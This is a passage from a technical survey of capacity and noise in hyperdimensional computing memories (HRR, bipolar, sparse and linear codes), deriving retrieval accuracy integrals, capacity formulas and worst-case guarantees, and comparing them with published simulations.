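HRR has an additional source of noise, because its unbinding is only approximate. Its codewords have Gaussian components with mean 0 and variance 1/N, so their expected squared length is 1. To unbind, the reader convolves the memory vector with the key's approximate inverse, which contains the key's own components in a different order. For a single pair with three components, the first component of the result is

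v₀(k₀² + k₁² + k₂²) + (v₁ + v₂)(k₀k₁ + k₁k₂ + k₂k₀)

The first bracket is the squared length of the key, which is close to 1. The last bracket multiplies the other components of the value. It is close to 0 in high dimensions but rarely exactly 0, so the result includes a small amount of each of those components.

Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, extend this calculation, which goes back to Plate, to a memory of M pairs. They use it to analyse an image model that stores its internal description of a picture as an HRR. The unbound vector splits into

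(1 + ξ)v₁ + η + λ₂ + … + λ_M

Here ξ is the squared length of the key minus 1. It has mean 0 and variance 2/N, and it makes the whole value slightly longer or shorter. The other parts have the following variances in each component.

| Part | Origin | Variance per component |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | the wanted value | 1/N |
| η | the inexact inverse | (N − 1)/N² |
| λ₂ + … + λ_M | crosstalk from the other pairs | (M − 1)/N |

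The variances come from counting products. A component of one crosstalk term is a sum of N² products of three Gaussian numbers, one from the key used for reading, one from the other key and one from the other value. Each product has variance 1/N³, so the component has variance 1/N. A component of η is a sum of N(N − 1) such products.

For large N, the inexact inverse therefore adds about as much noise as one more stored pair. Even with a single pair, the noise is as strong as the value, so the reading has a cosine of only about 1/√2 = 0.71 with the value. With M pairs, the cosine is about 1/√(M + 1), compared with 1/√M for bipolar vectors.

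Adding η and the crosstalk gives a noise variance of about M/N per component. The variance of the wanted value is 1/N, so Velasquez Olivera and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/M. They also show that this ratio stays the same if all components have some variance other than 1/N.

The ratio 1/M and s = √(N/M) describe the same noise. The ratio 1/M compares variances in one component, whereas s compares a mean with a standard deviation after the dot product has added up N components. In that sum, the contributions of the wanted value all have the same sign, so the signal grows by a factor of N and its square by N². The noise contributions partly cancel, and their variance grows only by a factor of N. The ratio of squared signal to noise variance therefore rises from 1/M to N/M, and its square root is s. For 100 pairs in 10,000 dimensions, the ratio rises from 0.01 in one component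 to 100 in the score, and s is again 10.

### Plate's variances for the scores

The step from components to scores assumes that the noise in different components is uncorrelated. Plate points out that this is not true in HRR, so he calculates the means and variances of the dot products directly. In his table, the pair being read out contributes a mean of 1 and a variance of (6N + 4)/N² to the right codeword's score, and a mean of 0 and a variance of (2N + 2)/N² to a distractor's score. Every other pair adds a variance of 1/N to both scores.

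For large N, the right codeword's score then has a variance of about (M + 5)/N and a distractor's about (M + 1)/N. The wanted pair contributes 6/N of the right codeword's variance, with 2/N each from variation in the value's length, variation in the key's length, and the overlap between η and the value. The overlap would contribute only 1/N if the components of η were uncorrelated, but their correlations double it.

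The inexact inverse accounts for most of the difference between HRR and bipolar vectors. Plate's unitary keys, for which the approximate inverse is exact, reduce the two variances to (M + 1)/N and M/N. A plain sum of M Gaussian vectors without keys has the same variances, so binding with unitary keys adds no further noise. In Plate's example of a plain sum, with three vectors in 64 dimensions, the score has a standard deviation of 0.25 for a stored vector and 0.217 for any other vector.

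The table below compares the standard deviations for 512 dimensions, with scores scaled so that the right codeword's mean is 1.

| Scheme | Right codeword, M = 3 | Distractor, M = 3 | Right codeword, M = 100 | Distractor, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bipolar vectors | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| Gaussian values, unitary keys | 0.088 | 0.077 | 0.444 | 0.442 |
| HRR with Gaussian keys | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.444 |

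With three pairs, the correct codeword's score varies twice as much in HRR as with bipolar vectors. The schemes are within 3% of each other at 100 pairs, where most of the variation comes from crosstalk. The formula s = √(N/M) is therefore accurate for HRR when many pairs share a vector, but it overestimates s for the small records that Plate had in mind.

Plate also considers unbinding with the exact inverse of an ordinary Gaussian key. This recovers the value perfectly when the memory holds only one pair, but it usually makes the reading worse when the memory holds other pairs. The exact inverse generally has a larger norm than the key, so it amplifies the crosstalk from those pairs.

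### Noise from outside the memory

The contents of the memory determine the crosstalk. Errors in physical hardware and biological neurons add to it. Frady and colleagues derive s for three cases with such errors and confirm the formulas in simulations. The examples below use bipolar codewords with N = 10,000 and M = 100, for which s is 10 without external noise.

In the first case, white noise enters once, during readout. White noise here means an independent Gaussian number in each component, with mean 0 and variance σ². It adds to the variance of M that the stored pairs already cause in each component:

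s = √(N/(M + σ²))

Noise with a variance of 1, as large as a codeword component, lowers s only to 9.95, the same effect as adding one pair. The effect depends on the variance of the noise relative to that of the codeword components. For HRR, whose components have variance 1/N, noise with a variance of 1 would be equivalent to N extra pairs.

The same noise does far more damage if it enters every time the memory stores a pair. After M steps its variance has grown to Mσ², which gives

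s = √(N/(M(1 + σ²)))

With σ² = 1, s falls to 7.1, as if the memory held 200 pairs instead of 100. Noise at each step lowers s by the same percentage however many pairs there are, whereas a fixed amount of readout noise has a smaller relative effect as more pairs are stored.

The last case is a sign error. If each component changes sign with probability p, the formula is

s = √(N(1 − 2p)²/(M + 2p))

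A component with the wrong sign subtracts from the right codeword's signal instead of adding to it, so each flip lowers the signal by twice the component's contribution. With 10% of the signs flipped, the signal falls by 20% and s is 8.0, about the same as for 156 pairs without errors. At p = 0.5 the signal disappears. The 2p in the denominator makes almost no difference. For a distractor, direct calculation gives a variance of exactly M per component, because a flip changes the sign of a component but not its size.

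Setting components to zero does less harm than flipping them. Zeroing 10% of the memory vector's components leaves 9,000, which work like a shorter memory vector, so s is √(9,000/100), or about 9.5.

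## From noise to retrieval error and storage capacity

Cleanup returns the codeword with the highest score, so a reading is correct only if the right codeword outscores all D − 1 distractors. On average, its score exceeds each distractor's by s = √(N/M) standard deviations of the noise, but a larger codebook makes it more likely that noise will cause at least one distractor to score higher.

### The accuracy integral

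Suppose every score is in units of the noise's standard deviation, with the distractors' mean at 0. The right codeword then scores s + h, where h is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that such a number lies below x. One distractor stays below the right codeword with probability Φ(h + s). The distractors' noise is independent, so all of them stay below it with probability Φ(h + s) to the power D − 1. Averaging over the possible values of h gives the accuracy integral of Frady and colleagues:

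1 − ε = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + s)]^(D−1) dh

The integral runs from −∞ to ∞, and φ(h) = exp(−h²/2)/√(2π) is the normal density.

When s = 0, the right codeword has no advantage. The integrand is then the derivative of Φ(h)^D/D, which rises from 0 to 1/D, so the accuracy is 1/D, the same as guessing. For s = 2 and D = 4, the values in the eight-dimensional example, the integral gives about 82%, although eight components are too few for the scores to follow a normal distribution closely.

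For more than two codewords and s above zero, the integral has no closed form, but it is easy to evaluate numerically. Frady and colleagues give a short program that divides the range of the correct codeword's score into about 2,000 intervals. For each interval, it multiplies the probability that the score falls there by the probability that every distractor scores lower.

The integral assumes that right and wrong scores are equally noisy. When M is small, the h inside the brackets should be multiplied by the standard deviation of the right codeword's score divided by that of a distractor's. Both versions of the theory print this ratio inverted, which makes little difference when M is large. The normal approximation fails for a single bipolar pair, because the right codeword always scores exactly N, the highest possible score. Confusion then arises only if two codewords are identical.

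### From the integral to a capacity formula

Deriving a formula for M takes four steps, and the first is exact. With only one distractor (D = 2), retrieval is correct if the right codeword's score exceeds the distractor's. The difference between the two scores has mean s and variance 2, because each score contributes a variance of 1. The accuracy is therefore Φ(s/√2), or 92% for s = 2.

With more distractors, Frady and colleagues treat the reading as D − 1 separate duels and multiply their probabilities:

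1 − ε ≈ [Φ(s/√2)]^(D−1)

The comparisons between the right codeword and each distractor are not independent, because they all use the right codeword's score. If that score is low, several distractors may beat it at once, but this still produces only one wrong reading. Multiplying the probabilities for the individual comparisons treats these losses as if they occurred in different readings, so it predicts too many errors.

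The third step replaces the normal tail with an exponential. By the Chernoff–Rubin bound, the probability of losing one duel is at most ½ exp(−s²/4). Finally, for a small number y, (1 − y)^(D−1) is close to 1 − (D − 1)y and never below it. Together these steps give

ε ≈ ½(D − 1) exp(−s²/4)

and, solved for s²,

s² = 4[ln(D − 1) − ln(2ε)]

Since s² is N/M, the number of pairs is

M = N / (4 ln[(D − 1)/(2ε)])

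All three approximations underestimate the capacity, so the memory can hold at least this many pairs if the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every score.

The number of pairs M grows in proportion to the dimension N, but depends only logarithmically on the codebook size D and the error rate ε. By the formula, a codebook of 1,000 and an error rate of 1% require 43 dimensions per pair. Increasing the codebook to a million raises that to 71. Cutting the error rate tenfold adds 9.2 dimensions per pair for any codebook size. With 100 pairs in 10,000 dimensions, D can reach about 1.4 billion before ε exceeds 1%.

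For N = 10,000, D = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 231 pairs. Using the normal tail instead of its exponential bound gives 275, and evaluating the full integral gives about 304. The table shows these three estimates for other cases with N = 10,000.

| Codewords D | Error rate ε | Formula | Product of duels | Full integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.01 | 349 | 442 | 466 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 294 | 364 | 472 |
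| 1,000 | 0.01 | 231 | 275 | 304 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 191 | 221 | 232 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 141 | 159 | 189 |

The exponential bound causes most of the shortfall for small codebooks, but treating the duels as independent causes more of it when codebooks are large and error rates are high.

Frady and colleagues also derive a tighter formula from a newer approximation to the normal tail. It divides s² by 1.08 and subtracts about 1.07 from the logarithm, which gives 277 pairs in the main example, almost the same as the product of duels gives. However, the formula uses a lower bound for the tail, so it no longer guarantees a safe estimate, and the researchers found that it can overestimate accuracy when D is large.

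### A gradual decline

The integral also shows what happens when a memory holds more pairs than the formula's recommended number. The next table again uses N = 10,000 and D = 1,000.

| Pairs M | s | Accuracy from the integral | Product of duels | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.1 | 99.98% | 99.97% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 5.8 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 88% |
| 400 | 5.0 | 95% | 82% | 4% |
| 500 | 4.5 | 88% | 46% | below zero |
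| 700 | 3.8 | 70% | 2% | below zero |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 47% | almost 0 | below zero |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 17% | almost 0 | below zero |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.7% | almost 0 | below zero |

As M grows, accuracy stays almost flat at first, starts to drop after about 300 pairs, falls most steeply between 500 and 700, and then levels off in a long tail. It falls below one half a little before 1,000 pairs. Even with as many pairs as the memory vector has components, a reading is right 17 times as often as a guess. There is no definite point at which the memory is full, so any capacity figure depends on the error rate the user chooses. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of N to M, so a 1,000-dimensional vector gives the same accuracy with one-tenth as many pairs.

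The approximations become inaccurate well before retrieval becomes unreliable. At about 400 pairs, the formula predicts almost no correct readings, but 95% are correct. The product of pairwise win probabilities stays accurate for slightly more pairs, but at s = 0 it gives (½)^(D − 1) instead of 1/D. Both approximations are useful for designing a memory with few errors, but they are misleading for one that tolerates many.

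### When every reading must succeed

A user may want all M readings to be right together, with a probability of, say, 0.99. The union bound makes this simple: if each reading fails with probability at most 0.01/M, the chance of any failure is at most 0.01. M now appears on both sides of the equation,

M = N / (4 ln[(D − 1)M/0.02])

and a few rounds of trial and error lead to 157 pairs for N = 10,000 and D = 1,000. With the full integral and independent readings, the figure is about 181. Demanding a perfect record instead of 99% accuracy per reading therefore costs roughly a third to two fifths of the pairs.

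The stricter requirement also makes the relationship between M and N slightly nonlinear. With more pairs, more readings can fail, so each has to be more reliable, and capacity grows a little more slowly than the dimension.

### Plate's threshold tests

Plate analysed retrieval as a series of yes-or-no tests, one per codeword, rather than as a choice of the highest-scoring codeword. His simplest case is a plain sum of M Gaussian codewords without keys. Retrieval computes a score for every codeword in the codebook and accepts those above a fixed threshold. It fails if it misses even one stored codeword or accepts one that the sum does not contain. Let q be the probability of failure.

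With scores scaled so that a stored codeword averages 1, he puts the threshold at ½. He then adds up the error probabilities of all D tests, gives every test the largest variance that occurs, (M + 1)/N, and bounds the normal tail by an exponential. The result is that

N = 8(M + 1) ln(D/q)

dimensions are always enough, under a mild condition that any practical memory meets.

The factor of 8 is twice the 4 in the formula for s². A threshold halfway between the two means leaves each score a margin of s/2, so the probability of crossing it falls as exp(−s²/8). In a direct comparison, the margin is the full gap s, while the noise in the difference is only √2 times as large, so the probability of error falls as exp(−s²/4). Frady and colleagues point out that the threshold test also counts some harmless events as errors, such as when a distractor rises above the threshold but the right codeword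 scores higher.

Bound pairs are harder, because the keys are unknown in Plate's version of the task, so the reader has to test all D² combinations of two codewords, one as key and one as value. He distinguishes one kind of test that the reader should accept and five kinds to reject. The kinds to reject differ in how many of the two codewords occur in the memory and in whether the reader is testing a codeword against itself. The guarantee becomes

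N = 16(M + 2) ln(D²/q)

The extra factor of 2 comes from testing a codeword against itself. In that case, almost every product of two different components in the circular convolution occurs twice. The two copies are equal rather than independent, which doubles the variance of the score. Only D of the D² tests compare a codeword with itself, but the bound uses the larger variance for all of them.

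Plate also solved his equations numerically, with the best threshold instead of ½, for 2 to 14 items and codebooks of 100 to 10 billion. He then fitted simple expressions to the solutions:

- for plain sums, N = 3.16(M − 0.25) ln(D/q³)
- for bound pairs, N = 4.5(M + 0.7) ln(D/(30q⁴))

The constants and the powers of q have no derivation behind them.

For three pairs from a codebook of 1,024 and q = 0.01, the guarantee requires 1,477 dimensions, while the fit requires only 366. With 512 dimensions, the fit predicts about a one-in-a-thousand chance of any error, which supports Plate's remark that such a vector holds three pairs comfortably.

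The different definitions matter more in a larger memory. With N = 10,000, D = 1,000 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound guarantees 31 pairs. The fit gives about 100, although these values are far outside the range it was made for. The contest with known keys allows about 181 pairs if the 1% is the chance that any reading fails, and 304 if it is the chance that each reading fails. Much of the gap between 31 and 304 therefore comes from the task and the definition of failure, and the rest comes from the looseness of the bound.

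These figures assume that the codewords are independent and that none occurs in more than one pair. If either assumption fails, Plate expects the memory to keep working, but with more errors. His calculation slightly underestimates the probability of a perfect record, though, because some of the scores are correlated, so a memory vector with one error is likely to have more. For nested structures, he counts every term in the expanded sum as a stored item and finds that capacity again grows almost linearly with the dimension. Deeper structures do slightly worse than shallow ones with the same number of terms, unless the keys are unitary.

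### Comparing all stored codewords with all others

Gallant and Okaywe's *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2013) proposes binding by multiplication with a random matrix, but its capacity analysis covers a plain sum of M bipolar codewords. Retrieval compares codewords directly with the sum, and succeeds if every codeword in the sum scores higher than each of L others.

The scores have the same means and variances as in the readout of bound pairs, so the difference between a stored codeword's score and any other's has mean N and variance N(2M − 1). Let T(z) be the probability that a normally distributed number exceeds its mean by at least z standard deviations. One comparison then goes wrong with probability T(√(N/(2M − 1))). There are ML comparisons, so the probability of complete success is about

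1 − ML × T(√(N/(2M − 1)))

as long as this is above roughly 0.9.

The same expression also applies to bound pairs with known keys if L is set to D − 1, because each of the M readings involves D − 1 comparisons. For 10,000 dimensions, 1,000 codewords and a 1% chance of any error, it gives a capacity of about 178 pairs, close to the 181 from the integral.

Gallant and Okaywe tested the formula in simulations, with 200 trials for a sum of 20 codewords and 100 trials for a sum of 100 codewords. The table shows the dimensions needed for complete success in at least 98% of cases, next to Plate's 99% guarantee for plain sums.

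| Codewords in the sum | Other codewords | Formula | Simulation | Plate's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 899 | 900 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6,927 | 7,000 | 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | not run | 148,000 |

The formula and the simulation agree to within about 1%. The guarantee is roughly twice as large, and the slightly stricter success rate explains only a small part of the difference.

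Many uses don't require complete success. Gallant and Okaywe also measured how many dimensions are needed for 90% of the highest-scoring codewords to belong to the sum. For 20 codewords among 1,000 others, 350 dimensions were enough, and for 100 among 100,000, about 2,500. Accepting two wrong codewords in the top 20 reduces the number of dimensions needed by more than half. Gallant and Okaywe add that for language, statistics on which words tend to occur together could improve recognition further. The formulas don't include these statistics because they treat all codewords as equally likely.

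Gallant and Okaywe also cite a simulation by Plate in which a sum of 14 codewords among 1,000 others needed 850 to 900 dimensions for 99% success, and call it comparable to their own results. Plate's fitted expression matches the simulation well, giving 900 dimensions, but their formula gives only about 630. Adjusting their formula for Gaussian codewords, which vary in length, raises this to about 670. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the fixed threshold, since comparing the scores directly lets the cutoff vary with each sum.

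### Theory against simulation

The integral has passed more varied tests than the formulas. Frady and colleagues stored random sequences of letters and counted how many were read back correctly. One series of tests used 27 symbols and varied the vector dimension, while another fixed the dimension at 2,000 and varied the alphabet size. For bipolar vectors, the predicted curves coincided with the simulated ones in all these settings, including the range where most readings fail. With 27 symbols, the fit was just as close for the other schemes, including the random matrices of Gallant and Okaywe. Kleyko and colleagues also report that the theory predicts the expected accuracy very closely, and that researchers have extended it to classification tasks.

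Independent measurements agree on the overall pattern but use different criteria. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) measures how many dimensions each scheme needs to retrieve the members of a sum with 99% accuracy. It doesn't require 100% because a single wrong retrieval would then decide the outcome. Codes with complex components were among the most efficient. This is consistent with the theory, in which each complex component counts as two dimensions, and the paper warns that the schemes need different amounts of memory per dimension.

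With sparse binary codes, unlike the other families, accuracy jumped from very low to almost perfect as the dimension increased. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* suggests that this happened because the sums became denser with each added vector, since the tests included no thinning step afterwards. The gradual curve of the integral applies to plain addition, where a component can grow without limit.

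*Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) reports much higher capacities. It compares the similarity between a sum and its members with a threshold of 2/√N, and finds that roughly 50 items fit in 256 dimensions, 100 in 512 and 200 in 1,024. Capacity doubles when the dimension doubles, as the theory predicts. These capacities also follow from the expected cosine between a sum of M items and one of its members, 1/√M, which equals 2/√N when M is N/4, or 64 items for 256 dimensions.

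However, about five dimensions per item gives an s of only 2.3. With 1,000 codewords, cleanup would pick the right one about 18% of the time. A stricter reading of the same measurements halves the capacities to 25, 50 and 100 items, but accuracy would still be just under one half. The threshold shows that stored items tend to be more similar to the sum than a typical unrelated vector is, but to be identified, an item must be more similar to the sum than every unrelated vector. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* recommends rather conservative limits, and Kleyko and colleagues note that the capacity theory can reproduce some of the results of both empirical studies.

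### Keys that have no value

So far every query has had a correct answer. If some keys have no value, as with blank fields in a form, the reader must first decide whether the memory holds anything under the queried key. Cleanup alone cannot decide this, since some codeword always has the highest score.

Frady and colleagues add a threshold θ, on a scale where the right codeword's mean score is 1 and a distractor's is 0. If no codeword reaches θ, the reader reports that the key is empty. For a key that has a value, the probability of a correct answer is the accuracy integral with a higher starting point:

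∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + s)]^(D−1) dh, from h = (θ − 1)s to ∞

For an empty key, all D codewords must stay below the threshold, which happens with probability

[Φ(θs)]^D

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on filled and empty keys, weighted by the proportion of each. Only filled keys count towards M. With a codebook of one symbol, the task reduces to classical signal detection, in which an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. In simulations with 10% of the positions empty, the rates of correct answers and correct rejections matched the theory at every threshold tried.

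Raising the threshold θ causes fewer false alarms, in which the reader returns a value for an empty key, but more misses, in which the right codeword scores below θ. The table gives both rates for N = 10,000 and D = 1,000.

| Threshold θ | Misses, M = 200 | False alarms, M = 200 | Misses, M = 400 | False alarms, M = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 18% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 74% |
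| 0.7 | 1.7% | 0.04% | 6.7% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 7.9% | 0.001% | 16% | 3.1% |

The halfway point is a poor threshold here because any of 1,000 codewords can cause a false alarm but only one can cause a miss. Plate found the same asymmetry in a much smaller case, with three codewords out of 100 in 64 dimensions. The best threshold there was 0.651, and even with it, all 100 codewords were classified correctly only 68% of the time.

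Detecting whether a key has a value is also harder than identifying the value. With 400 pairs, cleanup returns the right value for 95% of the filled keys, but no threshold keeps both misses and false alarms low. At θ = 0.75, the reader misses about 11% of the values and raises a false alarm for about 8% of the empty keys. A memory that has to recognise empty keys should therefore hold fewer pairs than one whose keys all have values.

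The best threshold depends on the number of pairs and on which codewords the memory holds. A threshold of 0.6 works well for 200 pairs, but with 400 it produces a value for three out of four empty keys. Plate therefore advises against fixed thresholds in practice. He prefers to choose the most similar codeword and use a low threshold only to detect when a value is absent.

In his simulated sentences, which have few terms, a low threshold was enough. The sentence "John ate" has no object, and querying it for one gave a highest score of 0.07, while the lowest score for a correctly retrieved role in the other sentences was 0.27. As an alternative, he suggests returning no answer when the best score is not clearly higher than the second best.

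## Guarantees without the Gaussian assumption

The capacity formula M = N / (4 ln[(D − 1)/(2ε)]) treats every score as normally distributed. The central limit theorem justifies this only in the limit of many independent terms, so the formula gives an estimate without a guarantee. The theorem does not show how large the approximation error is for a given N, whether the formula remains accurate at very small error rates, or what happens when the terms depend on each other. The formula also assumes that the stored pairs were chosen without looking at the codewords.

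### Finite dimensions and small error rates

By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the probability that a sum of n fair coin flips falls below any given value differs from the normal approximation by at most about 0.5/√n. With 100 pairs in 10,000 dimensions, a score is a sum of about a million flips, so this bound is about 0.0005. Keeping ε at 1% with 1,000 codewords requires each comparison to fail at most about once in 100,000 readings. The bound is fifty times larger than that failure rate, so it is too loose to prove that the requirement is met.

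Hoeffding's inequality gives a proof for memories with independent random keys. Suppose the right codeword and a distractor differ in A components, which is about half of them. Only these components affect the difference between the two scores. The right codeword leads by 2A, and the crosstalk changes this lead by twice a sum of A(M − 1) fair coin flips. By Hoeffding's inequality, the crosstalk cancels the lead with probability at most exp(−A/(2(M − 1))). Averaging over the random distractor and adding up all D − 1 distractors gives, for two or more pairs,

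ε ≤ (D − 1) exp(−N/(4M))

This is exactly twice the Gaussian estimate, and it holds for every N and every error rate. For N = 10,000, D = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, it guarantees 217 pairs, compared with 231 from the capacity formula. The normal approximation therefore introduces very little error for this kind of memory, and dependent terms and deliberately chosen pairs are bigger problems.

### Coherence and every possible set

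Thomas and colleagues prove a guarantee that is deterministic once the codebook is fixed. It uses only the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different codewords. In the simplest case, the memory is a plain sum of M bipolar codewords, and the decoder accepts every codeword that scores at least N/2.

A stored codeword contributes N to its own score, and the other M − 1 can lower the score by at most μN each. A codeword that is not in the sum scores at most MμN. Every decision is therefore correct if

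μ < 1/(2M)

The argument does not require the overlaps to be independent or to cancel. It holds even when they all push a score in the same wrong direction.

The inequality must be strict, although the theorem as worded also allows μ = 1/(2M). For example, two codewords with four components that differ in one place have a cosine of ½. If the memory holds only one of them, M is 1 and the other scores 2, which equals the threshold N/2, so the reader wrongly accepts it. A slightly higher threshold, N(1 + μ)/2, avoids this and relaxes the condition to μ < 1/(2M − 1).

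For bound pairs, the limit μ must also apply to the overlaps between values and unwanted terms such as k₁∘k₂∘v₂. Thomas and colleagues again find that μ < 1/(2M) suffices. With K random keys, the chance that an unwanted term's overlap exceeds μ is at most D²K² exp(−μ²N/2), so the required N grows only logarithmically with K.

The guarantee extends to adversarial noise, but only if the coherence is some way below the limit. If an attacker can add any vector up to ω times as long as a codeword, the condition is

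ω < ½ − Mμ

A coherence of 1/(2M) leaves no room for noise. Halving the coherence to 1/(4M) allows noise up to a quarter of a codeword's length, but requires four times as many dimensions for random codes. No codebook can raise the tolerance above half a codeword's length, because subtracting slightly more than half of a stored codeword pushes its score below the threshold.

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial noise of the same length, because most of it is orthogonal to any given codeword. For 100 items, 1,000 codewords and a coherence of 1/400, a random codebook needs about 5.9 million dimensions. Under Thomas and colleagues' bound, Gaussian noise in that many dimensions can be about 490 times as long as adversarial noise, with a 1% chance of any error.

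### Every set or one fixed set

For random codewords, the earlier bound on coherence becomes, with μ = 1/(2M) and a chance δ of drawing a bad codebook,

N = 8M² ln(D²/δ)

The required dimension therefore grows with the square of the number of items. For 100 items, 1,000 codewords and δ = 0.01, the required dimension is about 1.47 million. A memory with 10,000 dimensions can hold only eight items under this guarantee.

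Thomas and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for a set that someone fixes before drawing the codebook. The overlaps in a score are then independent and partly cancel, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their sum instead of to each one separately. The required dimension is

N = 8M ln(2D/δ)

which is about 9,800 for 100 items, and 10,000 dimensions can hold 102. This is nearly the same as Plate's guarantee for plain sums, but it does not need his normal approximation.

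The fixed set can be non-random, such as the words of a sentence, however regular the language is, as long as nobody picked them by inspecting their vectors. Many memories can also share the same codebook with few added dimensions. For a million memories of 100 items each, all chosen in advance, the chance of any error stays below 1% with about 20,800 dimensions, only about twice as many as for one memory.

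The extra factor of M protects against someone who knows the codebook. In 10,000 dimensions, an attacker could pick one codeword as a target and store the 100 most similar codewords out of the other 999. Their dot products with the target average about 175, so the target scores about 17,500 although it isn't stored, while the stored codewords score about 10,000. About 20 well-chosen codewords would push the target over the threshold.

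Random keys offer no protection against an attacker who knows both the keys and the codewords. For each key, the attacker can choose the value that most favours a particular distractor over the right answer. With 1,000 codewords in 10,000 dimensions, about 22 such pairs are enough to make a chosen query fail, whereas the memory can hold 217 pairs fixed in advance. Keeping the codewords secret restores the fixed-set guarantee, provided the attacker cannot learn them from the answers.

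The extra factor comes from the number of possible sets, since there are about e³²² ways to choose 100 codewords out of 1,000. Multiplying the failure probability of one set by this number adds 322 to its logarithm, and this term grows roughly in proportion to M. With about 267,000 dimensions, the guarantee covers every set. This is less than a fifth of what the coherence argument requires, so low coherence is sufficient but not necessary. Random codes still need far more dimensions to cover every set than to cover one, because the attack with the 100 most similar codewords succeeds up to about 123,000 dimensions.

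### Superposition as random sketching

Clarkson and colleagues get similar results from the theory of sketching, which compresses vectors with random matrices while approximately preserving their lengths. They represent a set as a list of D zeros and ones, with a 1 for each symbol in the set. Multiplying this list by a matrix whose columns are the codewords, scaled by 1/√N, gives the superposition of the set.

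By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a matrix preserves the length of a given vector to within a relative error r, with failure probability δ, if N is on the order of ln(1/δ)/r². The squared length of a list of zeros and ones is the number of ones, so the squared length of the memory vector estimates the size of the set. Similarly, the squared length of the difference between two memory vectors estimates how many symbols occur in only one of the sets.

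The dot product of two memory vectors estimates the size of the intersection of their sets, with an error of at most about r√(PQ), where P and Q are the set sizes. Rounding to the nearest integer gives the exact size if the error is below ½, which requires N to be of the order of PQ ln(1/δ). Testing whether a symbol belongs to a set of M items is the special case in which the second set has one member. Testing all D symbols takes on the order of M ln(D/δ) dimensions, the same growth as in the fixed-set guarantee.

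Computing the exact size of an intersection takes many more dimensions than testing membership. For two disjoint sets of 100 symbols, a normal approximation gives about 265,000 dimensions for a 99% chance of rounding correctly to zero. The worst-case bound of Thomas and colleagues has an error of PQμ, so for the same sets it would require a coherence μ below 1/20,000 and about 15 billion dimensions. Applications that only need to know whether two sets overlap heavily can use far fewer dimensions.

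Most of these bounds show how the dimension grows but omit the constant factor, so they cannot determine the size of a real memory. One proof by Clarkson and colleagues does give the constant. For a sum of many codewords, with each component of the sum rounded to +1 or −1, it requires the dimension N to exceed 56M ln(2D/δ). The table compares this bound with other results for recovering 100 codewords from a codebook of 1,000, with at most a 1% chance of any error.

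| Method | Sets covered | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian estimate with a threshold of N/2 | one fixed set | 7,300 |
| Thomas and colleagues, fixed-set guarantee | one fixed set | 9,800 |
| Clarkson and colleagues, rounded sum | one fixed set | 68,400 |
| counting all sets | every set | 267,000 |
| Thomas and colleagues, coherence | every set | 1,470,000 |

Rounding accounts for only a small part of the difference between 68,400 and 7,300, since a Gaussian estimate for the rounded sum is about 11,400. The proof uses a convenient lower bound for the mean score of a stored codeword that is less than half the true mean. Using the true mean reduces the number of dimensions required for the guarantee to about 15,300.

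### The graph of shared symbols

Bound pairs may depend on each other when they share symbols. Clarkson and colleagues describe this with a graph in which each symbol is a vertex and each stored pair is an edge between its two symbols. In an ordinary record, each key occurs in only one pair and no symbol is both a key and a value, so the bound pairs are independent random vectors even if several keys share a value. The results for plain sums therefore also apply to such records.

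Cycles in the graph break this independence. For example, the four pairs a∘b, b∘c, c∘d and d∘a sum to (a + c)∘(b + d). Each component of the sum has mean 0 and variance 4, as it would for four independent pairs, but it equals 4 or −4 in a quarter of cases rather than an eighth. Estimates based on the variance alone are therefore too low for how often large values occur.

Clarkson and colleagues cover all such graphs by considering how one component of the memory vector changes when one symbol's sign flips there. Every pair containing that symbol also changes sign. The symbol's partners have random signs, so these changes partly cancel, and their total is typically about the square root of the number of pairs involved. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the variation of a quantity using the sum of the squares of such changes. Here that sum is roughly twice the number of stored pairs, since each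 pair has two symbols. The result is therefore much the same whether one symbol occurs in many pairs or every symbol occurs in a few.

The squared length of the memory vector (with the same 1/√N scaling) then matches the number of pairs to within a relative error r if N is of the order of ln³(M/(rδ))/r². The logarithm is cubed because the result allows any graph, whereas independent codewords need only the first power. If each binding contains k symbols instead of two, the power rises to k + 1 and the constant factor also grows steeply.

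This bound applies to counting pairs and, by extension, to estimating how many pairs two memories share. It does not guarantee that a lookup returns a single value, because the same key may appear in more than one pair in the graph.

Sequences raise a similar problem when rotating a symbol's codeword encodes its position, because two rotations of the same codeword contain the same random numbers. The bound of Clarkson and colleagues for sequences grows with the square of the number of times the most frequent symbol occurs. Different symbols have independent codewords, so a sequence without repetitions avoids this problem.

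### Linear codes

Raviv (2024), in *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing*, builds codebooks in which unwanted terms are also codewords. These codebooks are linear codes, which are sets of bipolar vectors that contain the componentwise product of any two of their members. From k independent generator vectors, a linear code produces 2ᵏ codewords, each the product of a different subset of the generators.

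Raviv divides the generators into two groups, one for keys and one for values. Every product of a key and a value is then a codeword of the full code. If k₁ and k₂ are different keys, the unwanted term k₁∘k₂∘v₂ is also a codeword, but never one of the values. Its dot product with any value therefore has magnitude at most μN, where μ is the coherence of the full code.

Reading the memory with k₁ gives these limits:

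score of v₁ ≥ N − (M − 1)μN

score of any other value ≤ μN + (M − 1)μN = MμN

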